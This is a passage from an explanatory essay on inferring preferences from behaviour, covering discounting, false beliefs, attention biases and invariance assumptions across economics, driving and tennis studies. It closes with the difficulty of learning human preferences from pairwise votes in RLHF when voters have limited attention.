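Suppose we know that someone is a naive, noisily rational planner with exactly these discount weights. Skalse and Abate prove that the remaining ambiguity is as large as under ordinary discounting, with one free number for each state, but that it does more damage. We can see why by comparing the person's rewards with another set that leads to the same behaviour.

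| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes joining things | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For the second person, buying is worth 1 and exercising is worth −1, with no delayed reward. Both people therefore value buying a membership at 1 more than going home and exercising at 1 less, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities. Suppose a friend wants to help and judges the outcome with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9. At the gym, exercise is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the first person and −1 to the second. The friend should push the first person to exercise and let the second go home.

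Behaviour at the gym reveals only the reward for exercising plus half the reward for the benefits, because the person gives the next step half weight, but the friend needs the first reward plus nine tenths of the second. If the person had discounted at an ordinary rate of 0.9, their choices would have revealed exactly what the friend needs. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Unless the γ used to judge policies matches the person's own discount for the first step, any reward function in such an environment has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy.

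Even a fully known planner can leave the direction of an important preference open. A reward function and its exact opposite no longer both fit the behavior, but two reward functions that disagree about exercise still can. It is also unclear what counts as regret, because the person wants to exercise while on the street but not once in the gym, and the friend has to decide which view should prevail. Skalse and Abate note that a "better" policy no longer has a single meaning. Choosing a meaning is a normative assumption that knowledge of the planner doesn't supply.

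Comparing people who want the same things but differ in patience can help recover their rewards. Suppose two gym-goers both have the first set of rewards, with ordinary discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. We can infer from their choices that exercise, including its discounted benefits, is worth −1 to the first and 11 to the second, compared with leaving. The difference of 12 is 0.4 (the difference between their discount factors) times the reward for the benefits, so the benefits must be worth 30 and the act of exercising −16.

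That calculation uses the two discount factors, which are usually unknown. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, observe that the set of possible rewards is larger when they are unknown. Their two algorithms look for one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each expert that together reproduce everyone's behaviour. There is some reason for optimism, because in the example with 10 states each additional person adds 20 new numbers and only one new unknown. Rawat and Rust describe the work as showing that different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors. Yao and colleagues claim only to characterise the set of solutions, and Abbring and Daljord's two discount factors show that having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single answer.

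### False beliefs

The assumption of rational expectations removes 270 of the 301 unknowns, so the inference depends heavily on it. Suppose someone can go to a greengrocer's that is always open or a bakery that may be closed, and their choices show that they value the bakery trip as much as a certain reward of 1.8. If they think the bakery is open with probability q and value cake at C, we learn only that qC = 1.8. Cake could be worth 2 to someone who is 90% sure that the bakery is open, or 3 to someone who is 60% sure. If the bakery is open 60% of the time, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that cake is worth 3. If the person is too optimistic about opening hours and is 90% sure the bakery is open, that estimate is 50% too high.

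A choice that doesn't depend on the belief can settle the question. Once the person is standing in front of both desserts, opening hours no longer matter, and their choices show how much more they like cake. The observer can also infer beliefs when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

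False beliefs are hard to tell apart from temptation. Suppose someone sets out towards the greengrocer's, passes the bakery and comes home with cake. They may have wanted cake all along, or wanted fruit and given in, or found the greengrocer's unexpectedly closed. Observing other trips would help. A person who wanted cake all along would take the shortest way to the bakery even when it led nowhere near the greengrocer's, and a sophisticated planner who wanted fruit would choose a street without a bakery. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, addressed this kind of problem and was one of the first attempts to include such biases when inferring preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier methods for hyperbolic discounters, including this one, lacked a formal account of what they could identify.

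If we know the form of a false belief, we may need only one number to describe it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model the *illusion of control*, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. They raise every true probability to a power n and rescale the results to sum to 1. With n = 2, a person treats an 80% chance of success as 94%. They model optimism by giving more weight to outcomes the person values. In both models, a single parameter replaces the 270 unknown beliefs, provided that the observer knows the true probabilities and the bias has the assumed form.

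### Looking a few steps ahead

People also differ from the standard planner in how far ahead they look, and the same person may look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues tried to infer this distance together with the reward. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway.

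Kim, Jeong and colleagues started from a standard method in which one network learns to distinguish human moves from a program's moves, while the program learns to make its moves indistinguishable. The network's scoring rule then serves as the reward function. They trained several planners on one shared reward function. Each planner added up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing task and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in the overtaking task, and used a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network learned how to mix the planners according to the situation. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what people did in episodes it hadn't seen.

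| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Mix of planners fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Mix of planners varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 69% | 79% |

The second and third methods have the same number of parameters, so the gain between them probably comes from letting foresight vary, not just from a more flexible model. Imitation still predicts best, as Christiano would have expected.

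It is much less clear that the new method inferred people's wants more accurately, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. Its rewards correlated with those of the standard method at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, close to the agreement between separate runs of the same method. Since the inferred rewards were similar, most of the improvement in prediction seems to come from a better planner. Results from the crossing task suggest that the method does separate planning from preferences. The researchers divided the task into ten kinds of situation, according to the person's position on the road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, even though people stood still more often in six, so the method attributes the waiting to planning rather than to a preference for standing still.

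If the inferred foresight is real, it might also relate to personality. In the overtaking task, more impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when close to another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their scores. However, this measure of foresight agreed poorly between training runs, at 0.17 to 0.28. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied less reported more anxiety, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. As a more direct test, Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose to put people under time pressure and see whether their inferred foresight shrinks.

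### Overlooking part of the scene

A driver who skids on ice may have misjudged it or never noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that the observer knows the reward function and wants to find out what the driver tends to overlook. This reverses the usual problem, in which the bias is given and the reward is unknown.

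In this model, a driver first forms a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects on the road, and then plans perfectly as though nothing else existed. A picture is more likely if it leads to a good plan and contains few objects. Each type of object also has a bias weight, which makes the driver more or less likely to notice objects of that type. The driver keeps the same picture for the whole trip.

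Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different weights for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the weights from 125 trips by each driver. This worked fairly well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, so even a driver with a strong tendency to overlook parked cars usually notices them. A bias is hard to measure if the stakes are high enough to override it. This is partly good news for a host or a robot, because the biases that are hardest to detect in this model also seldom affect what people do.

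They then asked whether an observer who knew nothing about attention could explain the same behaviour by adjusting the rewards. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and drove over two icy patches about equally often. The observer could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and could also adjust the noise and the discount factor. The best fit was a driver much more erratic than the simulated one, who sometimes missed the destination and largely avoided the second patch.

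This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, according to which some reward function fits any behaviour. An observer free to assign a separate reward to every action in every state could have reproduced the driver's choices exactly. This observer could only reward *types* of place, and that restriction made it possible to tell from the data that the assumed planner was wrong.

In a larger test, Banerjee and colleagues placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover three attention biases, such as a tendency to notice vehicles according to their direction of travel. But the simulated drivers followed the same model that the researchers used to interpret them, so the test shows that these biases can be recovered if the model is right. It isn't evidence that human drivers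 behave this way. The researchers leave testing the method on people, and inferring attention and rewards together, to future work.

### When a bias helps the observer

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is often harder to understand than a biased one. Like Shah and colleagues, they used simulated people whose true rewards were known.

One of their examples is a frozen lake, drawn as a small grid with a hole in the ice and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4 and is further away. The observer wants to know whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A rational person always walks around the hole to the larger reward, so the observer learns nothing about the smaller one by watching them. A myopic person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows about the short horizon can therefore work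 out the smaller reward's value from a single walk.

Behaviour is informative when it varies with the reward. Good planning can remove that variation, because one policy is often best under many reward functions. This is why the preferences of the noisily rational cake-eater were easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational one. The noisy eater's mistakes showed how much they preferred cake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one state and two actions, a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about which of many reward functions they have, while a noisily rational person's policy identifies it exactly.

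Short-sighted planning also made the reward function easier to infer in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane and the observer had to decide between four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour gave the observer only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify the right one. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged, which gave the observer 0.70 nats, about half of what was needed. In small random environments, Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality and found that all but one, a bias in how people perceive gains and losses, improved inference at some strength. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so knowing about a bias doesn't guarantee that it helps. Chan and colleagues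 suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

Recovering preferences this way depends on having the right model of the person. Suppose the observer sees the myopic person on the frozen lake walk to the smaller reward, but assumes the person is noisily rational. A noisily rational person would be likely to go there only if the smaller reward were nearly as good as the larger one, so the observer concludes that it is. In fact, the person never saw the larger reward, which is worth four times as much. Seeing more walks like this will make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. In the experiments, treating a biased person as noisily rational often led to worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess.

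However, an approximate model was often good enough. When the observer knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, inference was in many cases still much better than when assuming noisy rationality. It was also better when the observer mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, by assuming a person with a fixed horizon discounted the future steeply, or the reverse.

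## When does watching people in more situations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann write in their abstract that observing a person in enough environments cannot resolve the ambiguity caused by unknown rationality. But Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover a reward function, up to an added constant. Amin and Singh prove that, for a perfectly rational agent, the number of environments an observer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

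These results are compatible because they allow different planners. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, including one that acts on a person's wishes at home and against them on holiday. The positive results all make an *invariance assumption*, meaning that something about the person, such as their reward function, β, habits or beliefs, stays the same while the situation changes. An observation in one situation can then limit the possible explanations of behavior in another. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this in the body of their paper, where they say only that more tasks do not "necessarily" remove the ambiguity.

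### Swapping the order on the menu

Suppose the person who eats cake 80% of the time does so when the menu lists cake first. When it lists fruit first, they choose cake only 60% of the time. Let η stand for the pull of whichever dessert comes first. If this pull is equally strong on both menus, then

cake first: βΔ + η = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

fruit first: βΔ − η = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

Half the sum of the equations gives βΔ = 0.90, and half their difference gives η = 0.49. Without the order effect, the person would choose cake 71% of the time.

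The two menus separate η from βΔ, but not β from Δ. For that we need a choice between options whose difference in value we already know. Suppose the person also chooses between two prizes, shown in no particular order, where one is worth 2 more than the other, and they take the better one 88% of the time. Then 2β = ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so β is about 1. If the same β applies to desserts, Δ is about 0.9.

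We now have three observations and three unknowns, but each step of the calculation relied on an assumption.

| Result | Assumption | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.49 and βΔ = 0.90 | The order effect is equally strong on both menus | βΔ is 1.39 if only the fruit-first menu has a pull, and 0.41 if only the cake-first menu does |
| The 0.90 reflects value | Nothing else pulls the person towards cake | A habit of eating cake could account for all of it, leaving Δ = 0 |
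| β = 1 | The better prize is worth 2 more to this person | If it is worth 4 more, β is 0.5 and Δ is 1.8 |
| Δ = 0.9 | β is the same for prizes and desserts | If β is −1 for desserts, Δ is −0.9 |

More observations can test some of these assumptions. If the order effect is constant, the person should take the better prize 92% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. Any other result would mean that part of the model is wrong. But no record of choices can rule out the last row, in which someone competently pursues prizes but systematically defeats their own wishes about dessert.

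We can't safely assume that β is the same in every situation. People may take more care over a valuable prize than over pudding, and their foresight seemed to vary with the situation in the road-crossing and overtaking experiments.

Even a perfectly reliable invariance can't settle the direction of a preference by itself, because the opposite pair stays just as fixed across situations. In the example, we know that the person wants the better prize, so β must be positive for prizes, and the assumption of a shared β makes it positive for desserts too. In one of their experiments, Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to do the same for a whole planner. The observer therefore needs both some prior knowledge about what the person wants or how they plan and an invariance that extends that knowledge to other situations.

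### What people choose whichever way the menu runs

The order of a menu is a *frame*, a feature of how options appear that affects people's choices without changing what each option gives them. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what an observer can infer from choices made under different frames without assuming a formula like the exponential rule.

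Their method applies to groups of people. Suppose 80% of customers choose cake when the menu lists it first, and 60% of similar customers choose it when the menu lists fruit first. If listing a dish first never makes anyone switch away from it, the 60% who choose cake when it comes second would choose it on either menu. Another 20% would always choose fruit, and the remaining 20% would choose whichever is listed first. If the people who choose consistently are choosing what they want, three quarters of them prefer cake.

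The customers who follow the order could all prefer cake or all prefer fruit, so the share of *all* customers who prefer cake could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 75% if the customers who follow the order had the same tastes as everyone else, but people with no strong preference are probably more likely to follow it. Goldin and Reck develop tools for investigating how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame.

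The invariance assumed here is that the frame doesn't change what people want. This is plausible for a short menu but less so for Goldin and Reck's application, automatic enrolment into pension plans. Some employers enrol new staff unless they opt out, and others require them to sign up. Employees may reasonably take the default as advice. Changing it also takes time and paperwork, so someone who stays with the default under both systems may not be making a mistake.

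Employers could assign defaults at random to check whether the groups are comparable. But inferring preferences from consistent choices assumes that people choose competently, and random assignment can't test that assumption. Someone who orders cake from every menu out of habit, but would rather have fruit, would still count as preferring cake.

### Changing where actions lead

The menus changed how the options looked. Cao and colleagues instead change what happens after an action, which can remove the ambiguity that potential shaping creates.

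Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 can walk into a bakery or go home, and going home is worth 0. Walking in is worth w, and eating the cake inside is worth c. With γ = 0.9, the whole trip is worth w + 0.9c. If the person goes in 86% of the time, the trip must be worth 1.8. Cake might be worth 2 and walking in might be worth 0. Or cake might be worth −8 and walking in might be worth 9, as in the shaped rewards from earlier.

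Now suppose the bakery starts closing at random, so half of all trips end at a locked door. A trip is then worth w + 0.45c. If the person sets out 71% of the time, w + 0.45c must equal 0.9. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.45c = 0.9, so cake is worth 2 and walking in is worth 0. Under the shaped rewards, the person would have set out almost every time.

For the general result, recall that shaping adds γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to each reward, for some function h. A false reward function can fit the behaviour in both environments only if it results from shaping the true one by some h₁ in the first and some h₂ in the second, with

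γE₁[h₁(s′)] − h₁(s) = γE₂[h₂(s′)] − h₂(s)

for every state and action. E₁ and E₂ are averages over where the action leads in each environment. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces h₁ or h₂ to be the same in every state, which means the false reward function differs from the true one only by a constant. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations and only 20 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

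Their theorem then implies that either one reward function fits both environments, up to a constant, or none does. If none does, the observer knows that at least one of the assumptions is false. The bakery example needs a third environment to test the assumptions, because its two equations can always be solved for the two unknowns. If the assumptions hold, a person facing a bakery that is open three quarters of the time should set out 79% of the time.

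The environments also have to differ enough. If the bakery were open 95% of the time instead of half the time, the person would set out on 84.7% of days instead of 86%. An observer who overestimated the 84.7% by one percentage point would conclude that cake is worth 0.24, not 2. The same error in the original experiment would reduce the estimate only to 1.89. Cao and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to error often matters in practice, because observers have to estimate both the policy and the environment from limited data.

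The person must also know that the environment has changed. Someone who hasn't heard about the locked door will keep setting out 86% of the time. An observer who assumes they have heard must conclude that w + 0.9c and w + 0.45c are equal, which makes cake worth nothing and walking into bakeries worth 1.8. The invariance assumption is therefore that wants, β and the discount factor stay the same while the person's beliefs change to match the environment. This assumption is most doubtful just after a change, when people haven't had time to learn about it.

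Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows β and that it is positive. This assumption determines the direction of the person's preferences, and the second environment only adds detail.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to two or three experts who share a reward function but face different environments or have different discount factors. Rawat and Rust report that the same work also shows that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee correct predictions in other environments, even when the reward function is not completely identified. The reward function is now assumed to be the same across people, rather than for one person across situations. This assumption is reasonable for drivers who all want to reach the same address, but much less so for customers choosing dessert, because their tastes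 may differ.

### The same person as time runs out

A deadline can have the same effect as a new environment. If the bakery closes in one minute, the person may have time to walk in but not to eat, so walking in is worth only w. With two minutes left, it is worth w + 0.9c. In the example above, the person would walk in 50% of the time with one minute left and 86% of the time with two, which again gives w = 0 and c = 2. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward function up to a constant if the person can reach every state and their actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

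This requires the person to want the same things throughout. If the reward function could change at every step, w might be higher when there are two minutes left, and the full ambiguity would return. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that wants change only rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behavior in it, and then starting a new one. They prove that no other explanation involves fewer changes.

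Shehab and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, so their results don't show that people's wants rarely change. The method attributes every change in behavior to the reward function, because it assumes the planner never changes. If someone eats fruit until March and cake from April onwards, the method will infer one change of taste. An observer who assumed the person's wants were fixed would instead infer a loss of self-control.

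### What tennis servers believe

Rawat and Rust use *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), to show how a known reward, here winning the service game, can reveal beliefs. Before each serve, the server chooses whether to aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The server's beliefs are the chances that a serve in each direction will land in and, if it does, that the server will win the rally. These beliefs have to explain choices in 324 situations, which differ in the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and where the server aimed recently.

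Anderson and colleagues first assumed that servers plan ahead to the end of the game. Under this assumption, the beliefs that would justify the servers' choices were usually too pessimistic. Rafael Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer, but he served as if he expected to win 64%. The beliefs looked more accurate under the assumption that servers plan only to the end of the current point, which raised Nadal's figure to 81%. This assumption also fitted the choices best for four of the ten main pairings, while planning to the end of the game fitted best for only one. How pessimistic a server seems therefore depends on how far ahead we assume they plan.

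Anderson and colleagues still conclude that most of the inefficiency comes from mistaken beliefs. They calculate that Nadal could win about 92% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, up from 71%, by choosing better serve directions, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

Anderson and colleagues assume that servers' strategies and real chances of success stay the same from game to game. When they tested both parts of this assumption, they found no significant change in the chances of success between years, or between the first set of a match and later ones, but the strategies did change. They take this as further evidence that servers don't play optimally. It is also a problem for inferring beliefs, because if servers change their choices while their real chances stay the same, their beliefs may be changing too. A single estimate would then be an average of several beliefs.

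Other evidence suggests that players choose their serves well. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the game-theoretic prediction that a server does equally well in each direction. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the effect of recent serves. They detected unequal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when their model included this effect, but in only two when it did not.

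The anchor is also open to question. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same public database but drops the assumption that players care only about winning. A cautious serve is more likely to land in but less likely to win the point outright, and many professionals serve too cautiously to win as many points as possible. Klaassen and Magnus (2009) treated such departures as inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players are perfect maximisers and infers that they enjoy winning long rallies.

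On this interpretation, 119 of 151 players (79%) put extra weight on winning rallies, although the result is statistically significant for only 76 of them. Dupuy estimates that without this taste, the share of points players win on their own serve would be 0.4 percentage points higher. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

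Anderson and colleagues hold players' wants fixed and infer their beliefs, whereas Dupuy assumes perfect play and infers their wants. They examine different parts of the serve, so both could be right, but neither can establish their starting assumption from the serves alone. Dupuy notes that players talk about enjoying their matches and spend about 90% of their training on rallies. This is weak evidence, since rallies may take more practice. A better test would be to show players their statistics. Players with mistaken beliefs should then serve differently, while players who enjoy rallies should keep serving as before. The test would require another invariance, that seeing the statistics doesn't change what players enjoy, which seems a fairly safe assumption.

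### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Even if we know a perfectly rational agent's goal, we may not be able to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an agent that chooses the best decision according to its internal model of the world. The proof assumes the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we observed it.

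In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned that A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, and how often each works at each of two levels of blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the same blood pressure. Two models of the world make the same predictions about everything the AI has seen but different predictions about these new patients. In one, A would work for 80% of them and B for 20%, while in the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. We can't tell from the AI's past decisions which model it has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

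Only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Among them, A always worked and B worked half the time. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how well either treatment would work at that blood pressure. In the worst case for A, it would fail for all of them and B would always work. Bellot and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, we could be sure the AI would choose A only if more than two thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure. The new environment has to be similar enough to the old one for the known cases to outweigh the unknown ones.

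Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the same goal and the same model of the world when it moves to a new environment. An agent with a lot of practice in the original environment plausibly has accurate beliefs about it (grounding), but its beliefs about other environments may be wrong. People can likewise know exactly what happens in familiar situations and still disagree about what would happen in new ones.

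### Removing an option that nobody chose

People can also fail to choose something because they never noticed it. If someone takes fruit from a counter that also has cake, we can't infer that they prefer fruit unless they saw the cake. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. Under that assumption, if taking the cake away changes their choice, they must have noticed the cake, so we can infer that they prefer the fruit to it.

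Suppose the counter has fruit, cake and ice cream, and the person takes fruit. The next day there is no cake, and they take ice cream. If they hadn't noticed the cake on the first day, removing it would have made no difference, and they would have taken fruit again. So they must have noticed the cake and chosen fruit over it, which means they prefer fruit to cake.

We still don't know whether they prefer fruit or ice cream, even though they took ice cream when those were the only two options. They may like ice cream best but have missed it on the first day because the cake drew their attention to another shelf. Or they may prefer fruit but have missed it on the second day, when no cake drew them to that shelf.

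The method relies on behaviour that looks inconsistent. If removing unchosen options never changes what someone chooses, we learn nothing about their preferences, because they may notice only the option they choose.

A different invariance can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose people notice anything on a half-empty counter that they would notice on a full one. The person noticed the fruit on the first day, so they must have noticed it on the second day too, and their choice shows they prefer ice cream to fruit. But we can no longer infer that they saw the cake.

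The first assumption suits someone who doesn't know that certain options exist, and the second suits someone who finds a large display overwhelming. Choices can contradict the first assumption. If removing the cake from one counter implies that the person prefers fruit to cake, and removing fruit from another implies the reverse, then either their attention doesn't work as assumed or their tastes have changed. Without such a contradiction, we would need other evidence, such as a record of where the person looked.

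### What price changes reveal about attention

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) infer attention from prices instead of missing options. If all customers compare cake with fruit, only the difference in price matters. A 10-cent increase in the price of fruit should then move as many customers to cake as the same increase in the price of cake would move to fruit.

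This symmetry doesn't hold if some customers order their usual cake without looking at anything else. A higher price for cake may prompt some of them to look at the alternatives, but they won't notice a higher price for fruit. Suppose 20% of customers buy fruit. Adding 10 cents to the price of fruit moves 2% of all customers to cake, while adding 10 cents to the price of cake moves 5% to fruit. The difference of 3 percentage points comes from people who have started to compare. Dividing it by fruit's 20% share gives an increase of about 15% in the number of customers who compare.

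We can estimate how many people compare at today's prices by repeating the calculation at higher and higher prices for cake. Suppose the number of people comparing doubles as the price rises. If we assume that everyone compares once cake is expensive enough, then half of them compare at today's prices. The 20% who buy fruit are therefore 40% of those who compare. With β = 1, cake is ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at today's prices, not by the 1.39 we would infer if everyone were paying attention. If only 30% compared, two thirds of them would be choosing fruit and fruit would be ahead by 0.69, so ignoring inattention can reverse the inferred preference.

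Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also develop a version without a usual choice, in which a product's own features determine how likely people are to consider it. In a laboratory experiment, they used only people's final choices to recover both their preferences and their chances of considering each product. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold.

The main invariance is that an extra 10 cents matters equally whichever dessert it is added to. The method also assumes that the price of fruit doesn't affect whether people look beyond their usual cake. Both assumptions are less certain in a real shop than in a laboratory. Regular customers may resent paying more for their usual cake and switch to fruit in protest, even though they knew both prices all along. An observer using this method would mistake their resentment for inattention.

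## Does the problem return when people judge with limited attention?

To learn which answers people prefer, companies that train language models usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the votes to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Unlike the perverse planners of the impossibility theorem, the voters are trying to pick the better answer and often succeed. But they have limited time, and the better answer isn't always easy to recognise.

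Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is noisy rationality with two options and β fixed at 1, so the log odds of a vote equal the difference in reward. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the model assigns it a reward 0.41 higher than the other's, regardless of the question or how carefully people read.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether people have a preference about each answer and whether their votes capture it, as this practice assumes. It argues that votes range from strong evidence of a stable preference to no evidence at all, when the voter has no preference. With limited attention, a person may also vote almost at random even though they would strongly prefer one answer if they read both carefully.

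### When checking costs something

The economic theory of *rational inattention*, which goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003, describes how people ration their attention. A person decides how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better choice against what they give up to learn more. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses λ for the payoff the person gives up for each unit of information. The theory measures information by how strongly the person's choice depends on the facts.

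Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 how such a person chooses:

P(a | facts) = P₀(a)·exp(V(a)/λ) / Σ_b P₀(b)·exp(V(b)/λ)

Here P₀(a) is how often the person would choose a, averaged over all the facts they considered possible. The formula is the usual exponential rule with β = 1/λ, except that, as *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out, each option's value is shifted by the logarithm of P₀. For two options, this adds η = ln(P₀(1)/P₀(2)) to the log odds.

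Suppose one of two answers contains a serious error, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Picking the sound answer gives the voter 2 units of utility. If the effort of gathering each unit of information lowers the voter's utility by 1, the voter picks the sound answer 88% of the time. If it lowers utility by 10, that falls to 55%. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate the difference in reward as 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, though the error is equally serious in both.

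Suppose the voter has learned that the longer answer is the sound one three times out of four. At a cost of 1, they pick the longer answer 97% of the time when it is sound and 39% of the time when it is faulty. At a cost of 10, checking isn't worth the effort, so they always pick the longer answer. This is the best use of their limited time, but their votes then give no information about which answer contains the error.

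Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, turns this theory into a simple model of votes:

log odds = η + βΔ, with β ≥ 0

Δ is the difference in reward that the voter would find after considering everything relevant. Both β and η can vary from one pair of answers to the next. Xing presents the formula as a simplification that rational inattention motivates but doesn't fully justify, because the theory yields the formula for votes under one set of facts but not for an average over different sets of facts.

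### Close or hidden

Suppose 52% of voters prefer one answer, so the log odds are 0.08. The two answers may be almost equally good, with Δ = 0.08 and β = 1. Or one may be far better, with Δ = 8, but hardly anyone notices the difference, so β = 0.01. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the answers are *close*, and the second as hard because the difference is *hidden*. A Bradley-Terry model treats both comparisons as close.

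Hidden differences matter most for safety. A fluent answer may be subtly misleading, or a plan that looks helpful may carry long-term risks. Voters can see an answer's length, format and confident tone at a glance, but checking its reasoning takes work. As language models improve, more of their mistakes will likely take work to find.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Attention that varies between comparisons can do more than shrink the inferred differences. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. To make it concrete, suppose B and C are short and nearly identical, except that C contains a mistake that is obvious next to B. A is long and technical, so voters find it hard to compare with B or C. There is no default tendency, so η = 0.

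| Comparison | Δ | β | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right every time, but no set of scores can reproduce these votes under the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 2.4, but in the votes it does so by only 0.4. The best-fitting scores are a compromise of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B, even though A is better.

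When people see each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average share of the votes. B gets 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, while A gets 60% against both. B ranks first because C's mistake is easy to spot next to B.

The ranking therefore depends on which questions the company asks. If voters saw A and B together twice as often as the other pairs and still split the same way on each pair, the fitted scores would put A first. Collecting more votes with the original mix of pairs would only make the company more confident that B is best.

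Xing proves that scores can fit the log odds exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. The log odds meet this condition when attention is equal across comparisons, because equal attention multiplies every difference in R by the same number. They also meet it when voters have a consistent bias. If voters like long answers, each answer's score becomes βR plus a bonus for length, and the model fits perfectly while ranking a long, mediocre answer above a short, good one.

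### Which rewards fit the votes

A better statistical method might avoid the mistake about A and B, but no method can recover the rewards from votes alone without further assumptions. Xing's Proposition 3 has two parts. Below, ℓ_ij is the log odds that people choose answer i over answer j, and v_i is the reward that a candidate explanation assigns to answer i.

The first part lets η take any value for each pair. Then any rewards v and any attention levels β_ij ≥ 0 fit the votes exactly, with

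η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij(v_i − v_j).

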